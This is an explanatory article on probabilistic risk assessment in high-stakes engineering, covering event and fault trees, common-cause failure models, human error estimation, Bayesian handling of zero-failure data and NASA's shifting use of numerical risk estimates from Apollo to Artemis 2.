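# Probabilistic risk assessment in high-stakes engineering: how failure probabilities are calculated, and why institutions accept or reject them

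## What is probabilistic risk assessment, and what are the alternatives?

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a structured calculation of how likely a system's accidents are and how bad they would be. Engineers apply it to nuclear reactors, spacecraft, chemical plants and other systems whose worst accidents are too rare for their frequency to be estimated by counting. Some industries call it probabilistic safety assessment or quantitative risk assessment. Engineers also have other ways of making things safe, most of them older. Institutions that could state a risk number do not always want to. On 12 March 2026, NASA managers preparing to send four people round the Moon declined to state the chance of losing them. "I wouldn't actually put a number on it," one of the managers, Lori Glaze, said at a briefing reported in *How risky is the Artemis 2 astronaut launch to the moon?* (Wall, 2026).

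### Risk as the answer to three questions

*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) gives the usual definition of risk in probabilistic risk assessment. Assessing the risk of a course of action means answering three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it happens? Each scenario, together with its likelihood and the damage it would do, forms a triplet, and the risk is the set of all these triplets.

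Boyer (2017), who led a risk analysis branch at NASA, introduces the method in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* with the small example of a leak of hydrazine, a toxic and flammable rocket fuel. Sensors may or may not detect the leak, valves may or may not isolate it, and the escaping fuel may or may not damage the flight electronics or the scientific instruments. Boyer counts nine possible sequences of events, each of which needs its own likelihood: three end harmlessly, three lose the mission's science, and three lose the spacecraft.

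Many people shorten the definition to "risk is probability times consequence", and Hansson, in *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, lists this expected value as one of the meanings of "risk". Kaplan and Garrick call the shortened version misleading. A one-in-ten chance of one death and a one-in-100,000 chance of 10,000 deaths both give 0.1 expected deaths, yet few people would plan for them the same way. Multiplying also hides which scenario the damage comes from, which an engineer needs to know to reduce the risk.

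### What "how likely" means

Kaplan and Garrick distinguish two readings of the second question, which they call *frequency* and *probability*. A frequency is the outcome of repeated trials. For example, anyone who watches a power plant for long enough can measure how many times per year its turbine trips, or shuts itself down. A probability, in their usage, is a degree of belief. Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, gives a mission to Mars as the typical case. The mission will happen only once, so its probability of success is a degree of confidence and can't be counted from repeated trials.

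Kaplan and Garrick measure such a belief by comparing it to a blindfolded draw from a basket of coupons numbered from 1 to 1,000. A person who gives the Mars mission a probability of 0.632 is exactly as confident that it will succeed as that the coupon drawn will be numbered 632 or less. Kaplan and Garrick also use this definition to answer engineers who refuse to use probability because they have too little data. They argue that probability is the science of handling a lack of data, unlike statistics, which is the science of handling data.

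One objection to treating probability as a degree of belief is that it could vary from person to person. Kaplan and Garrick, following the physicist E. T. Jaynes, answer that two rational people with the same information must arrive at the same probability. This requirement governs how people reason from information, but it doesn't settle what counts as information. In their turbine example, the analyst combines the plant's record with those of "similar" plants, and someone has to judge which plants are similar. Two careful analysts can judge this differently and so reach different probabilities without either making a mistake.

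Analysts also distinguish uncertainty by its source. *Uncertainty and Uncertainties*, a training lecture from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), illustrates this with a safety relief valve, which opens to let out excess pressure. The number of times a valve will operate before it fails varies randomly, even between valves from the same batch, and further study of the batch will not change that. The true failure rate for that type of valve, however, is fixed but not known exactly, and more testing reduces the uncertainty about it. Specialists call random variation "aleatory" uncertainty, from the Latin for dice, and lack of knowledge "epistemic" uncertainty, from the Greek for knowledge.

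In industry-wide counts from the same lecture, emergency diesel generators failed 214 times in 75,452 attempts (0.28%), and explosive valves, which a small charge forces open, failed 3 times in 713 (0.42%). The two rates are similar, but engineers know the generators' rate much more precisely. A standard calculation that assumes almost no prior information puts the true rate, with 90% confidence, between about 0.25% and 0.32% for the generators and between about 0.15% and 1% for the valves.

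Whether an uncertainty counts as random variation or ignorance can depend on the question. For example, the growth of a crack in a weld depends on the copper content of the metal and the shape of the flaw. An analyst asked about a weld picked at random treats those conditions as chance, because they vary from weld to weld. When the question is about one particular weld, uncertainty about them counts as ignorance, because an inspector could in principle measure them.

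Kaplan and Garrick combine the two distinctions by treating the frequency as a real but unknown quantity and assigning degrees of belief to its possible values. The result of a PRA is then a curve, such as the one Boyer shows with a mean of 1 in 90 and a 90% range from 1 in 127 to 1 in 63. Quoting only the mean leaves out the analysts' uncertainty.

### Engineering without probabilities

Most safety engineering does not use such a curve. Apostolakis (2003), in *How Useful is Quantitative Risk Assessment?*, describes the traditional procedure. Engineers postulate a failure and work out its consequences. If these are unacceptable, they make the failure less likely or its effects milder, usually by adding a spare component or a wider margin, without calculating how much less likely it has become. A facility that meets all the resulting requirements poses no "undue risk", a phrase that nobody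 quantifies. Engineers often call this approach deterministic, which Apostolakis considers a misnomer because the uncertainties remain. Paté-Cornell (2025) notes that qualitative assessments generally end by describing the risk with adjectives, as "small" or as bigger than some other risk.

The tradition has four main tools. A simple example, a relief valve on a steam vessel, shows what each is useful for. The figures for the valve are invented.

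A *safety factor* is the load at which a part fails divided by the greatest load that its designers expect. If the body of the valve bursts at 400 bar and the designers expect at most 100, the factor is 4. The factor indicates how much corrosion, poor steel or error in the pressure calculations the valve body can withstand. This margin gives some protection whatever the cause, including causes that nobody has listed. The factor does not give the probability of bursting, which can differ widely between two valve bodies with the same factor if the steel of one varies more in strength. For this reason, a research programme described by PNNL, a US government laboratory, would base safety margins on the probabilities of how components perform.

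Regulators also choose a set of severe but credible accidents and require the design to survive each one. Cunningham's *Considerations of Uncertainty in Regulatory Decision Making* lists these *design-basis accidents* among the ideas on which American reactor rules were based from the 1960s. For the valve, the worst case might be that every other steam outlet closes while the boiler runs at full heat, and the engineer makes the valve large enough for that case. Under a companion rule, the single-failure criterion, the engineer assumes that one safety component does not work when the accident happens, and so adds a second valve. Neither rule covers accidents worse than those in the set.

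*Failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA) lists the ways each component can fail and the consequences, usually without probabilities. The valve may stick shut, and the vessel can then burst. It may also open and fail to close, so that the vessel loses its water. The second failure is easy to overlook because a valve meant to prevent an accident starts one. An FMEA covers Kaplan and Garrick's first and third questions, what can go wrong and what the consequences would be, but not their second, how likely it is. They call such a list the hazard, as opposed to the risk.

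*Defence in depth* is the use of several safeguards in succession, so that no single failure causes an accident. In Cunningham's example of fires in nuclear plants, the safeguards prevent fires from starting, detect and put out those that start, and protect important equipment from any that keep burning. An automatic cut-off for the heat and a strong building round the vessel might back up the steam valve. Laying out these layers shows an engineer what remains if the valve fails, but not how much each layer reduces the risk or whether one cause could disable several of them.

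A PRA adds the missing likelihoods. Suppose the pressure rises far enough to need the valve once every two years, and that the valve sticks shut on one occasion in 1,000 and sticks open on one in 50. The vessel then goes unprotected about once in 2,000 years and loses its water about once in 100. The single-failure criterion requires a second valve. If the two fail independently, both stick shut together only once in two million years. But both valves now open each time, and either may stick open, so the vessel loses its water about once in 50 years instead of once in 100. Whether the second valve is worth adding depends on how bad each accident is, and an engineer using only the four traditional tools would not have framed the choice this way.

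However, the calculation covers only the failures that analysts included. "Once in two million years" also assumes that no shared cause can disable both valves, such as the same fitter making the same mistake on each. Such a common-cause failure would make the true failure rate much higher. The safety factor doesn't depend on assumptions about what causes an overload, which is a reason to keep it even where a good PRA exists.

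Apostolakis reports a comparison of FMEA and PRA on the Space Shuttle's auxiliary power units. The FMEA had produced 313 scenarios, and conservative screening put 106 of them on a list of critical items. An early PRA of the same units attributed 99% of the chance of losing the crew or vehicle to only 20 scenarios, two of which were not on the critical list. The 99% is a share of the risk that the analysts modelled, so it does not prove the rest of the list harmless, but the two missing scenarios are hard to dismiss. According to NASA's 2002 procedures guide for PRA, such scenarios can escape notice because several fairly likely and nearly harmless events can combine into a disaster, and a method that considers failures one at a time is poorly suited to finding the combination.

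Apostolakis and Boyer both want to keep the older methods alongside PRA. Boyer wants PRA to rank the contributors to risk so that FMEA analysts and reliability engineers can concentrate on the largest. Apostolakis leaves some problems entirely to traditional methods. For example, he relies on extensive testing and diverse programs to guard against software faults, because he thinks the available models of software failure rates rest on dubious assumptions.

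### Five things an institution may accept or refuse

Whether an institution "uses" PRA involves five separate issues, and an institution can take a different position on each. People who disagree about whether it does are often arguing about different issues.

1. Calculating the number. The institution obtains an estimate of how likely a stated harm is over a stated period or mission.
2. Publishing it. The institution discloses the estimate to people other than those who build, run or approve the system.
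3. Using it to rank improvements. The institution compares how much each scenario adds to the total, or how much each proposed change would take away, and directs its money and effort accordingly.
4. Using it as a limit. The institution fixes a value in advance and attaches a consequence, such as a redesign or the refusal of a licence, to any estimate above it. Other requirements continue to apply.
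5. Letting it decide alone. The estimate settles the decision, and no engineering rule or further judgement can overturn it.

Every item on the list after the first requires a calculation, but otherwise the items don't build on one another. For example, a company can rank its repairs by a number that it never publishes, and a government can publish a number without anyone using it. When an institution uses the number as a limit, meeting the limit is necessary for approval but not sufficient, so the institution can stop a launch because of a bad number but can't authorise one just because the number is good. A good number is sufficient only when the institution bases its decision on the number alone.

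An objection to one use of a PRA may not apply to another. If every estimate is ten times too low, the calculated total may fall below a limit that the true risk exceeds, but the ranking of the scenarios doesn't change. An error in a single scenario can change the ranking and lead people to spend money on the wrong repair.

In March 2026, NASA largely refused to publish probabilistic risk assessments for the mission. John Honeycutt, chair of the mission's management team, said the agency had pursued such assessments but he was not sure what they meant in reality. NASA had been more forthcoming in 2022, when it put the chance of losing the same type of capsule on its uncrewed test flight at 1 in 125 (Wattles, *Unanimous vote in risk assessment clears way for 4 astronauts to launch*).

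Ranking scenarios by risk is perhaps the easiest use of PRA to accept. The US Army sponsored a PRA of its chemical munitions incinerator at Tooele while the plant was still under construction. According to Apostolakis, one scenario dominated the risk to workers, in which vapour from the chemical agent built up and ignited in an airlock that fed a furnace. The project added a vent to the airlock and limited how long any item could stay there. Justifying those changes required trust only in the finding that this scenario outweighed the others, not in the absolute risk figure.

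Checking risk against a limit depends on the absolute estimate and on which figure is compared with the limit. Boyer says NASA uses the mean of the curve to check a requirement on the loss of a crew. The mean in his example is 1 in 90, which would meet a hypothetical limit of 1 in 80, although the analysts would still see a 5% chance that the true risk is 1 in 63 or worse. An institution that adopts a limit therefore has to say how it will treat the uncertainty.

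The NRC's fire-protection guidance, which Cunningham quotes, combines a numerical risk limit with other requirements. Under the optional rules it covers, a plant may make a change without prior approval only if the change adds less than one in ten million per year to the core damage frequency, the estimated number of accidents per reactor-year that would seriously damage the fuel. A second, stricter limit applies to large early releases of radioactive material. The change must also be consistent with defence in depth and keep sufficient safety margins, however small the calculated increase in risk.

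The NRC has separate terms for the last two positions. Its glossary entry *Risk-based decisionmaking* defines a "risk-based" decision as one that considers only the results of a PRA. "Risk-informed" regulation weighs those results together with fixed engineering requirements, and Apostolakis insists that responsible groups never go further than this. People outside the agency use the terms more loosely. Boyer's slides describe the NRC's oversight of reactors as "risk" based, by which he evidently means that it depends heavily on PRA. Under the NRC's definition, the phrase would mean that inspectors disregarded defence in depth, but the NRC told staff in its 1995 policy statement to use PRA to support defence in depth.

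## How is a failure probability calculated for a system that has rarely failed?

When a system fails often, analysts can find its failure rate without a PRA by dividing the number of failures by the operating time. Boyer imagines a fleet of 1,000 space stations that fly for 50 years each and suffer 60 losses. Dividing 60 by 50,000 station-years gives about 1.2 losses per 1,000 station-years. In fact there was only one station, which had flown for about ten years without a loss, so the same calculation gives a failure rate of zero, which is not credible. PRA analysts instead break the accident into smaller events that have happened often enough to count, such as a pump failing to start, and then calculate how those events combine.

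Suppose a plant needs emergency cooling about once a decade, or 0.1 times a year. It has two identical pumps, A and B, and either can supply all the cooling. Each pump fails 1 in every 100 times it is needed. If both fail, an operator has a last chance to restore cooling before the plant suffers damage. The calculation of how often this plant suffers damage follows steps that NASA (2004) required for its own PRAs.

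Analysts do much of the work before any arithmetic. They decide which outcome counts as the accident and study the plant as it is actually built and run, which may differ from the drawings. Then they list the initiating events, the disturbances that could start an accident. They can draw candidates from an FMEA. They can also group initiating events that require the same response from the safeguards and add their frequencies. The 0.1 a year in this example might combine breakdowns of the main cooling pump (0.06), blocked filters (0.03) and pipe leaks (0.01).

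### The event tree

An event tree is a diagram that follows an initiating event through the success or failure of each safeguard. The tree for this plant starts at the left with the demand for cooling and forks at the pumps. On the upper branch, at least one pump works and the plant is safe. On the lower branch, both pumps fail, and the line forks again on whether the operator restores cooling in time. Of the three paths, only the one where both pumps and the operator fail ends in damage.

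Analysts calculate how often a path occurs by multiplying the frequency of the initiating event by the probability of each branch along the path. Each probability is conditional on everything that has already happened on that path. For example, the operator's branch uses the probability that the operator fails to restore cooling when both pumps have just failed, which may be much higher than the probability of failing at the same task in a drill.

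If we leave out the operator for now and assume the pumps fail independently, both fail on 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of demands. With 0.1 demands a year, the plant loses its cooling 0.00001 times a year, or once every 100,000 years on average.

### The fault tree

The event tree includes the failure of both pumps but doesn't show how they could both fail. To show that, analysts draw a fault tree, which works backward from a failure to the combinations of component faults and human errors that could cause it. According to Boyer, Boeing and Bell Labs developed fault trees around 1960 to evaluate launch systems for nuclear weapons. Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues set out the method in *Fault Tree Handbook* (1981). Two of them had been teaching it to NRC staff and contractors since 1975. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) still described the 1981 handbook as the leading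 technical source on the subject.

The top event in this plant's fault tree is "no cooling from either pump". An AND gate below it joins "pump A fails" and "pump B fails", because both must happen to cause the top event. The analyst could continue downward by putting an OR gate under each pump failure, since a burnt-out motor, a jammed valve or a technician leaving the pump switched off would each be enough to cause it. Boyer advises stopping at the level of detail for which data exist. The events at the bottom of the tree are called "basic events", and the analyst needs a probability for each one.

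A component can appear in several fault trees. In Boyer's hydrazine example, the failure of a single controller appears both in the tree for not detecting the leak and in the tree for not isolating it. An analyst who calculated the two trees separately and multiplied the results would be treating one controller as two, and would greatly underestimate the probability that detection and isolation both fail. Analysts therefore join the trees and simplify their logic before putting in numbers.

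### When one cause disables both pumps

The calculation so far assumes that the pumps fail independently, but identical pumps in the same plant rarely do. Under the American PRA standard, as described in the NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), such components can be linked by their service conditions, environment, design or manufacturer, and maintenance. Boyer's example is contaminated lubricating oil that ruins several pumps.

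The *beta-factor model* is the simplest way to include such common-cause failures. The analyst takes the total failure probability of one component, *Q*, and assigns a fraction of it, β (beta), to causes that disable every component in the group. The rest belongs to the component alone:

*Q* = (1 − β)*Q* + β*Q*

Suppose that a tenth of pump failures have a shared cause, so β is 0.1. Each pump then fails by itself on 0.009 of demands, and a shared cause disables both on 0.001. In the fault tree, "pump A fails" becomes an OR gate with two inputs, a fault in A alone (call it *A*) and the shared cause (*C*). Pump B has the same structure. The top event still requires both pumps to fail, so it occurs when

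(*A* or *C*) and (*B* or *C*)

Multiplying this out gives four combinations: *A* with *B*, *A* with *C*, *B* with *C*, and *C* by itself. *C* alone causes the failure, so the two combinations that add a pump fault to it are redundant. This leaves {*A*, *B*} and {*C*}, the *minimal cut sets*, which are the smallest combinations of faults that cause the failure. Removing any fault from a minimal cut set prevents the failure by that route. A real PRA can have a great many minimal cut sets, and software finds them by the same kind of simplification.

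The analyst then multiplies the probabilities within each cut set and adds the results. The two separate pump faults contribute 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081, and the shared cause contributes 0.001, for a total of 0.001081 per demand. (Adding slightly overcounts cases where both cut sets occur together, but here the error is negligible.) With 0.1 demands a year, the plant loses its cooling about 1.1 times in 10,000 years, eleven times as often as in the first calculation. Each pump still fails on 1% of demands, but once pump A has failed, the chance that B fails too is about 11% instead of 1%.

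Boyer gives a similar example with two valves that each fail once in 1,000 demands and a β of 0.047. Including the common cause makes the failure of both 48 times more likely than if they were independent. With a third valve, the common cause makes the failure of all three 47,000 times more likely, and almost as likely as the failure of two. The two probabilities are so close partly because the beta-factor model cannot represent a cause that disables two valves but not the third. A more detailed model that allows for such partial failures reduces Boyer's figure for three valves from 47 to 26 in a million.

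For this reason, the NRC reports, American plant owners have mostly replaced the beta-factor model, although it remains useful where information is scarce. The agency adds that for a group of two components, the most common replacement uses the same parameters as the beta-factor model. The NRC's own models use "alpha factors", which analysts can calculate directly from records. Each alpha factor is the fraction of failure events in a group that disabled a particular number of components. If 10 of 100 recorded events in pairs of pumps disabled both, the alpha factor for two is 0.1.

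Now suppose that the operator tries to restore cooling after both pumps have failed, and fails 1 time in 10. Adding this failure (*O*) to both cut sets makes them {*A*, *B*, *O*} and {*C*, *O*}, and the plant suffers damage about 1.1 times in 100,000 years. That is almost the figure for two independent pumps with no operator, but the earlier figure assumed that the pumps shared no weakness, whereas this one assumes that the operator has as much time as the analyst supposed. Either figure would be badly wrong if its assumption were false.

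### What most deserves improvement

Importance measures describe how much each basic event affects the total. The Fussell-Vesely importance is the share of the total that comes from cut sets containing the event. Risk reduction worth is the factor by which the total would fall if the event never happened, and risk achievement worth is the factor by which it would rise if the event were certain. The values for the cooling plant are as follows.

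| Basic event | Probability | Share of total (Fussell-Vesely) | Risk reduction worth | Risk achievement worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator fails to restore cooling | 0.1 | 100% | No limit (total falls to zero) | 10 |
| Shared cause disables both pumps | 0.001 | 92.5% | 13 | 925 |
| Pump A fails by itself | 0.009 | 7.5% | 1.08 | 9.2 |
| Pump B fails by itself | 0.009 | 7.5% | 1.08 | 9.2 |

The shares add up to more than 100% because each cut set contains several events.

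The operator's action is the most important thing to improve, since damage occurs only if the operator fails. Halving the probability of that failure would halve the total. Among the equipment, the most important thing to improve is whatever the two pumps have in common. Halving the probability of a failure shared by both pumps would cut the total by 46%, while halving the probability of one pump's separate faults would cut it by less than 4%. The owners would therefore gain more from having different crews service the two pumps, or from buying one from another maker, than from buying a more refined version of the same pump. Under the beta-factor model, a third identical pump would reduce the total by only 7%.

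Risk achievement worth instead shows where a lapse would most increase the frequency of damage. The shared cause is unlikely, but if it were present on every demand, damage would be 925 times as frequent. A plant manager who suspects that both pumps received the wrong oil therefore has reason to check at once, even though the shared cause contributes less to damage over the long run than the operator does.

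### Where the probabilities come from

The best source for a component's failure probability is a count of how often it has failed and how often it has been called on to work, like the industry-wide counts for diesel generators and explosive valves. A single plant seldom has enough failures of its own, so analysts pool reports from many plants into generic databases. The NRC's analysts, for example, pool diesel generators from several manufacturers. They also treat pooled machines in the same system as one group that a shared cause can disable, which they acknowledge may overstate the risk where the designs differ enough to give some protection. The Space Shuttle had so few failures that, according to Boyer, NASA's analysts took most of its values for common-cause failures from guidance written for nuclear plants.

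Human error is harder to count because it depends heavily on circumstances. Swain and Guttmann's Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), developed for nuclear plants, breaks a task into steps, gives each step an error probability, and adjusts it for conditions such as stress. In SPAR-H, a later and simpler NRC method, the analyst multiplies a nominal error probability by factors for up to eight conditions, including the time available, the complexity of the task, and the quality of the training and procedures. If the nominal probability of misdiagnosing the loss of both pumps were 0.01, and the analyst doubled it for stress and multiplied it by five for complexity, the result would be the 0.1 in the example. Harsher multipliers can push the result above 1, in which case a correction formula is needed. If the combined multiplier were 250, for example, the formula would reduce the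 result from 2.5 to 0.72.

Errors in the same accident are rarely independent. An operator who has misunderstood the situation tends to go on misunderstanding it, and a colleague reading the same instruments may make the same mistake. Suppose an operator and a supervisor each miss a problem 1 time in 10. Both would miss it 1 time in 100 if their errors were independent, but 1 time in 20 if the supervisor repeated the operator's mistake half the time. SPAR-H uses THERP's five-level scale of dependence, which runs from zero to complete. Analysts choose a level by considering whether the two actions involve the same crew, happen in the same place and close together in time, and have no new cues between them.

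The NRC also limits how reliable an analyst may assume people to be. It expects most error probabilities after an accident has begun to lie between 1 in 10 and 1 in 10,000, and recommends a minimum of 1 in 100,000 for a single failure. Even when operators have a long time to act, a very low value would require evidence that they could not make a mistake and fail to recover from it. During the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the operators had many hours and still made mistakes. The minimum is a policy for keeping analyses consistent, and no one has measured it.

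When there are no data, analysts turn to *expert elicitation*, a formal way of getting probabilities from specialists. The organisers define the quantity precisely, give every expert the same background material, and ask each for a best estimate, a range and their reasons. Some also test the experts on questions with known answers and give more weight to those who do well. How the organisers combine the answers can matter as much as which experts they choose. Suppose three specialists put the operator's chance of failure at 0.01, 0.1 and 0.3. The ordinary average is 0.14, but the geometric mean, which averages the orders of magnitude, is 0.07, so the calculated frequency of damage would differ by a factor of two. NASA recommended elicited values for broad comparisons of relative risk in design work, where it expected few data.

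### Estimating from zero failures

Some basic events have never happened. Suppose one tank supplies the plant's normal cooling and both emergency pumps, so a rupture would create a demand for cooling that neither pump could meet. Suppose also that tanks of this type have served for 1,000 tank-years without a rupture. The observed rate is zero, but a true rate of one rupture per 5,000 tank-years, or even one per 1,000, could easily have produced the same record.

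Bayesian estimation handles this by combining the record with a prior distribution, which expresses the analyst's degrees of belief before seeing the data. At a constant rate of λ ruptures a year, the probability of seeing none in *T* years is e^(−λ*T*). The *Jeffreys prior*, a standard choice for an analyst who wants to assume as little as possible, is proportional to 1/√λ. Multiplying the two gives a distribution for λ proportional to

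λ^(−1/2) × e^(−λ*T*)

This is a gamma distribution with mean 0.5/*T*, as if the tanks had suffered half a rupture. For 1,000 years the mean is 5 in 10,000 per year. The analyst believes the true rate has only a 5% chance of exceeding the 95th percentile, which is about 1.9 in 1,000. The 5th percentile is about 2 in a million, so the 90% range spans a factor of nearly 1,000. The choice of prior also matters a good deal with so little evidence. A prior that treats all rates as equally likely gives a mean of 1 in 1,000, twice as high.

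This method gives very cautious answers when applied to a whole system. For Boyer's one space station with ten years of safe flight, the mean would be 1 loss in 20 years. The cooling plant would need about 46,000 years without damage before its record alone supported a mean of 1.1 in 100,000. One remedy listed in *Zero Failure Data* (Atwood, 2014) is to break a complex system into parts that do have failure data, as event trees and fault trees do. The answer then depends on whether the analyst combined the parts correctly.

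Atwood's other remedies add more information about the component itself. Analysts can combine its record statistically with those of similar equipment, or choose a prior with a mean they consider reasonable that is otherwise as uninformative as possible. Suppose engineers judge from similar tanks that 1 rupture in 10,000 years is a reasonable mean. The prior is then equivalent to half a rupture in 5,000 years, and adding 1,000 years without a rupture lowers the mean to 0.5/6,000, or about 8 ruptures in 100,000 years.

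The difference changes the ranking of the plant's risks. If the operator can replace the lost water 9 times in 10, the Jeffreys estimate implies that the tank causes damage 5 times in 100,000 years, nearly five times as often as the pumps. The tank would then be the plant's largest risk even though it has never failed, mainly because there is so little evidence about it. With the estimate from similar tanks, the figure falls to about 0.8 in 100,000, slightly below the pumps. So before the owners spend money on a stronger tank, they should find out whether those other tanks are similar enough to theirs to justify using the lower estimate.

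### Carrying the uncertainty through to the answer

Each input has a range of plausible values, so the total does too. Analysts usually find that range by *Monte Carlo simulation*, or repeated random sampling. The computer draws a value for each uncertain input from its distribution, calculates the total, records it, and starts again. After many thousands of repetitions, the recorded totals form the curve that analysts report.

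The shared-cause cut set, {*C*, *O*}, makes up 92.5% of the total from the pumps and is simple enough to follow by hand. This example treats the frequency of demands as known. As before, the shared-cause probability has a mean of 0.001 and the operator's failure probability a mean of 0.1. Both are assumed to have lognormal distributions, which are bell curves on a logarithmic scale. Analysts describe the width of such a curve by its error factor, the 95th percentile divided by the median. The assumed error factors are 10 for the shared cause and 5 for the operator. One random draw from the two distributions might produce 0.0002 and 0.05, giving a damage frequency of 1 in a million per year. The next might produce 0.003 and 0.2, giving 60 in a million.

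Over many draws, the mean is 10 in a million per year, the same as the product of the average inputs. The median, the value that half the draws exceed, is 2.3 in a million. The 90% range runs from 0.14 to 39 in a million, and about 80% of the draws fall below the mean. A few draws in which both inputs are high raise the mean but hardly change the median.

If a regulator set a limit of 5 in a million, this plant would meet it by its median but not by its mean, though both correctly summarize the same curve. The mean is the right figure for predicting the number of accidents. A thousand such plants running for a century would have about one damage accident between them from this cause, whereas using the median would give only a quarter of one. But the mean depends heavily on the upper end of the curve, where analysts know least. If they doubled the error factor for the shared cause and kept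 its median the same, the median of the result would not change, but the mean would roughly double. In Boyer's spaceflight example, the choice hardly matters because the curve is narrow. The mean is 1 in 90 and the median is 1 in 94.

When two components share an unknown failure rate, a simulation should draw that rate once and use it for both. Suppose two pumps of the same model fail independently of each other, but at the same rate, which is equally likely to be 0.002 or 0.018 per demand. The average rate is 0.01, and squaring it gives a probability of 1 in 10,000 that both pumps fail on the same demand. The correct probability is the average of the two squared rates, which is 1.64 in 10,000. A simulation that drew each pump's rate separately would give the lower figure.

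Analysts test the structure of the model with sensitivity analysis, in which they change an assumption and recalculate. Replacing the β of 0.1 with Boyer's 0.047 cuts the plant's damage frequency by about half, from 11 to 5.6 in a million. Random sampling doesn't test the structure, so if the analysts had left out the shared cause altogether, as in the first calculation, sampling from the remaining inputs would not have revealed the omission.

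### What the procedure leaves out

Event trees usually leave out partial failures. Each safeguard either succeeds or fails, so the analyst must decide in advance whether a pump that delivers 70% of its flow has worked. The standard formulas also assume a constant failure rate. Boyer points out that this describes the middle of a component's life, after early defects have shown up and before it begins to wear out. A newly installed pump or an old one may fail more often than the formulas predict.

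Analysts also limit the analysis to keep it manageable. They can drop initiating events that they judge very unlikely from rough estimates made before the detailed analysis. NRC analysts normally calculate whether equipment will run for 24 hours after an accident begins. The NRC recognises that earthquakes and high winds could make a plant depend on its emergency equipment for much longer, but analysts usually keep the 24-hour period as long as the plant has reached a stable state by then.

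The NRC's common-cause models generally cover only components that do the same job in the same system, mainly because analysts have organised the failure records that way. Suppose the cooling plant's main pump has the same type of bearing as its emergency pumps. A defect in that bearing could stop the main pump, so that the emergency pumps are needed, and then stop both of them. The cooling-plant example includes main-pump breakdowns in the initiating event and shared causes among the emergency pumps in the fault tree, but it does not link the two. The NRC calls its omission of common causes across systems "nonconservative", meaning that it makes the calculated risk too low, and tells analysts to consider such causes separately when a problem affects similar parts in several systems.

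Machines that are deliberately different can still fail together if they share the same kind of part. At the Sequoyah nuclear plant in 1998, packing failed in both motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps, even though the two kinds of drive are meant to prevent simultaneous failures. The NRC advises analysts to mention this kind of failure as an uncertainty rather than model it explicitly, because the data are so sparse that the result would be more uncertain than useful. The analysis also can't include a cause in either tree if no one has thought of it, and Boyer warns that PRA is typically ineffective at finding failures from unknown or underappreciated interactions between systems.

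## Why did NASA abandon numerical risk estimates, and what brought them back?

NASA largely avoided calculating the risk of whole missions until after it lost the Space Shuttle Challenger in 1986. Engineers on American aerospace and missile programmes had developed fault trees in the early 1960s, while NASA was developing Apollo, and the agency later acknowledged that people might have expected it to lead the world in PRA.

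### The Apollo estimate

The usual explanation is that NASA abandoned numerical risk estimates because of one alarming early result. This account comes from Haggai Cohen, NASA's deputy chief engineer during Apollo, whose recollection appeared in IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989). According to Cohen, NASA hired General Electric to do a full numerical PRA of landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely, and the company put the chance of success at "less than 5 percent". The head of NASA felt the numbers could do "irreparable harm" if they became public, and he disbanded the effort.

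The evidence for this story is thin. Cohen was senior enough to know what happened, but he spoke about two decades later, and the magazine cites no copy of the study. Will Willoughby, Apollo's head of reliability and safety, confirmed that NASA "threw all that garbage out", but the magazine does not quote him on the 5 percent figure. NASA's 2002 guide to PRA introduces the story with "Legend has it" and describes a calculation "of some sort" with a very low result, without mentioning General Electric or giving a figure. *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, a 2021 conference paper by Harry Jones of NASA's Ames Research Center, treats the episode as fact, but its source is the magazine article.

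Jones quotes a second estimate, from a book by Eberhardt Rechtin, that 30 astronauts would die before 3 came home, even if every part of the mission went as well as anything had before. That gives each astronaut about a 1-in-11 chance of survival. This estimate of survival and the earlier estimate of success could both be right about the same design, because a mission can fail and still bring its crew home, as Apollo 13 did after an oxygen tank exploded. Neither account includes the calculation behind its figure.

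The flights themselves provide a test of the 5 percent. Seven missions set out to land on the Moon and six succeeded. If each had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of six or more successes would be

7 × 0.05⁶ × 0.95 + 0.05⁷ ≈ 0.0000001

or about 1 in 10 million. The estimate cannot describe the missions that flew. It may still have been reasonable for the design that General Electric studied, because NASA changed the design afterwards. A fire in the Apollo 1 capsule killed three astronauts during a countdown rehearsal, and engineers then reduced the combustible material in later spacecraft and improved the means of escape. Jones credits Apollo's success largely to the alarm that people in the programme felt about its risks, which made them plan conservatively and check details obsessively. If he is right, pessimistic estimates may have helped to make themselves wrong.

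Apollo's six landings in seven attempts refuted the 5 percent estimate, but the record was much too short to show that the danger was small. If each mission had an even chance of success, at least six of seven would succeed about 1 time in 16. NASA's inspector general now puts the risk of losing an Apollo crew at 1 in 10, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency's management of moon lander risk*. Nine crews flew to the Moon and all returned, which would happen 39% of the time at that level of risk.

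### Confidence by design

Willoughby objected to statistics in general, not only to the Apollo figure. He told IEEE Spectrum that they "have no place in engineering anywhere", and that engineers reduce risk by paying attention to the design. He argued that a test programme shows how often a part fails under test conditions, which may differ from those of a real flight. Engineers who rely on the test record can therefore feel safer, or less safe, than they should.

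This is a good argument against carrying a failure rate from one set of conditions to another. Before Challenger's last flight, for example, all 24 Shuttle launches had succeeded, but none had taken place in such cold weather. The argument is weaker against PRA, which does not have to rely on test records alone. Benjamin Buchbinder, who managed NASA's risk programme after the accident, thought PRA was mainly valuable for understanding a system's vulnerabilities. He argued that it could go further than qualitative design reviews in examining how subsystems interact, how people and the environment affect them, and which failures share a cause.

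After briefly trying PRA during Apollo, NASA relied mainly on failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). Analysts graded each failure by its worst consequence. Criticality 1 meant a threat to the crew or vehicle, Criticality 2 a threat to the mission, and Criticality 3 anything less. Cohen said that engineers calculated probabilities only for individual failures, when they had to justify keeping a part that had no backup.

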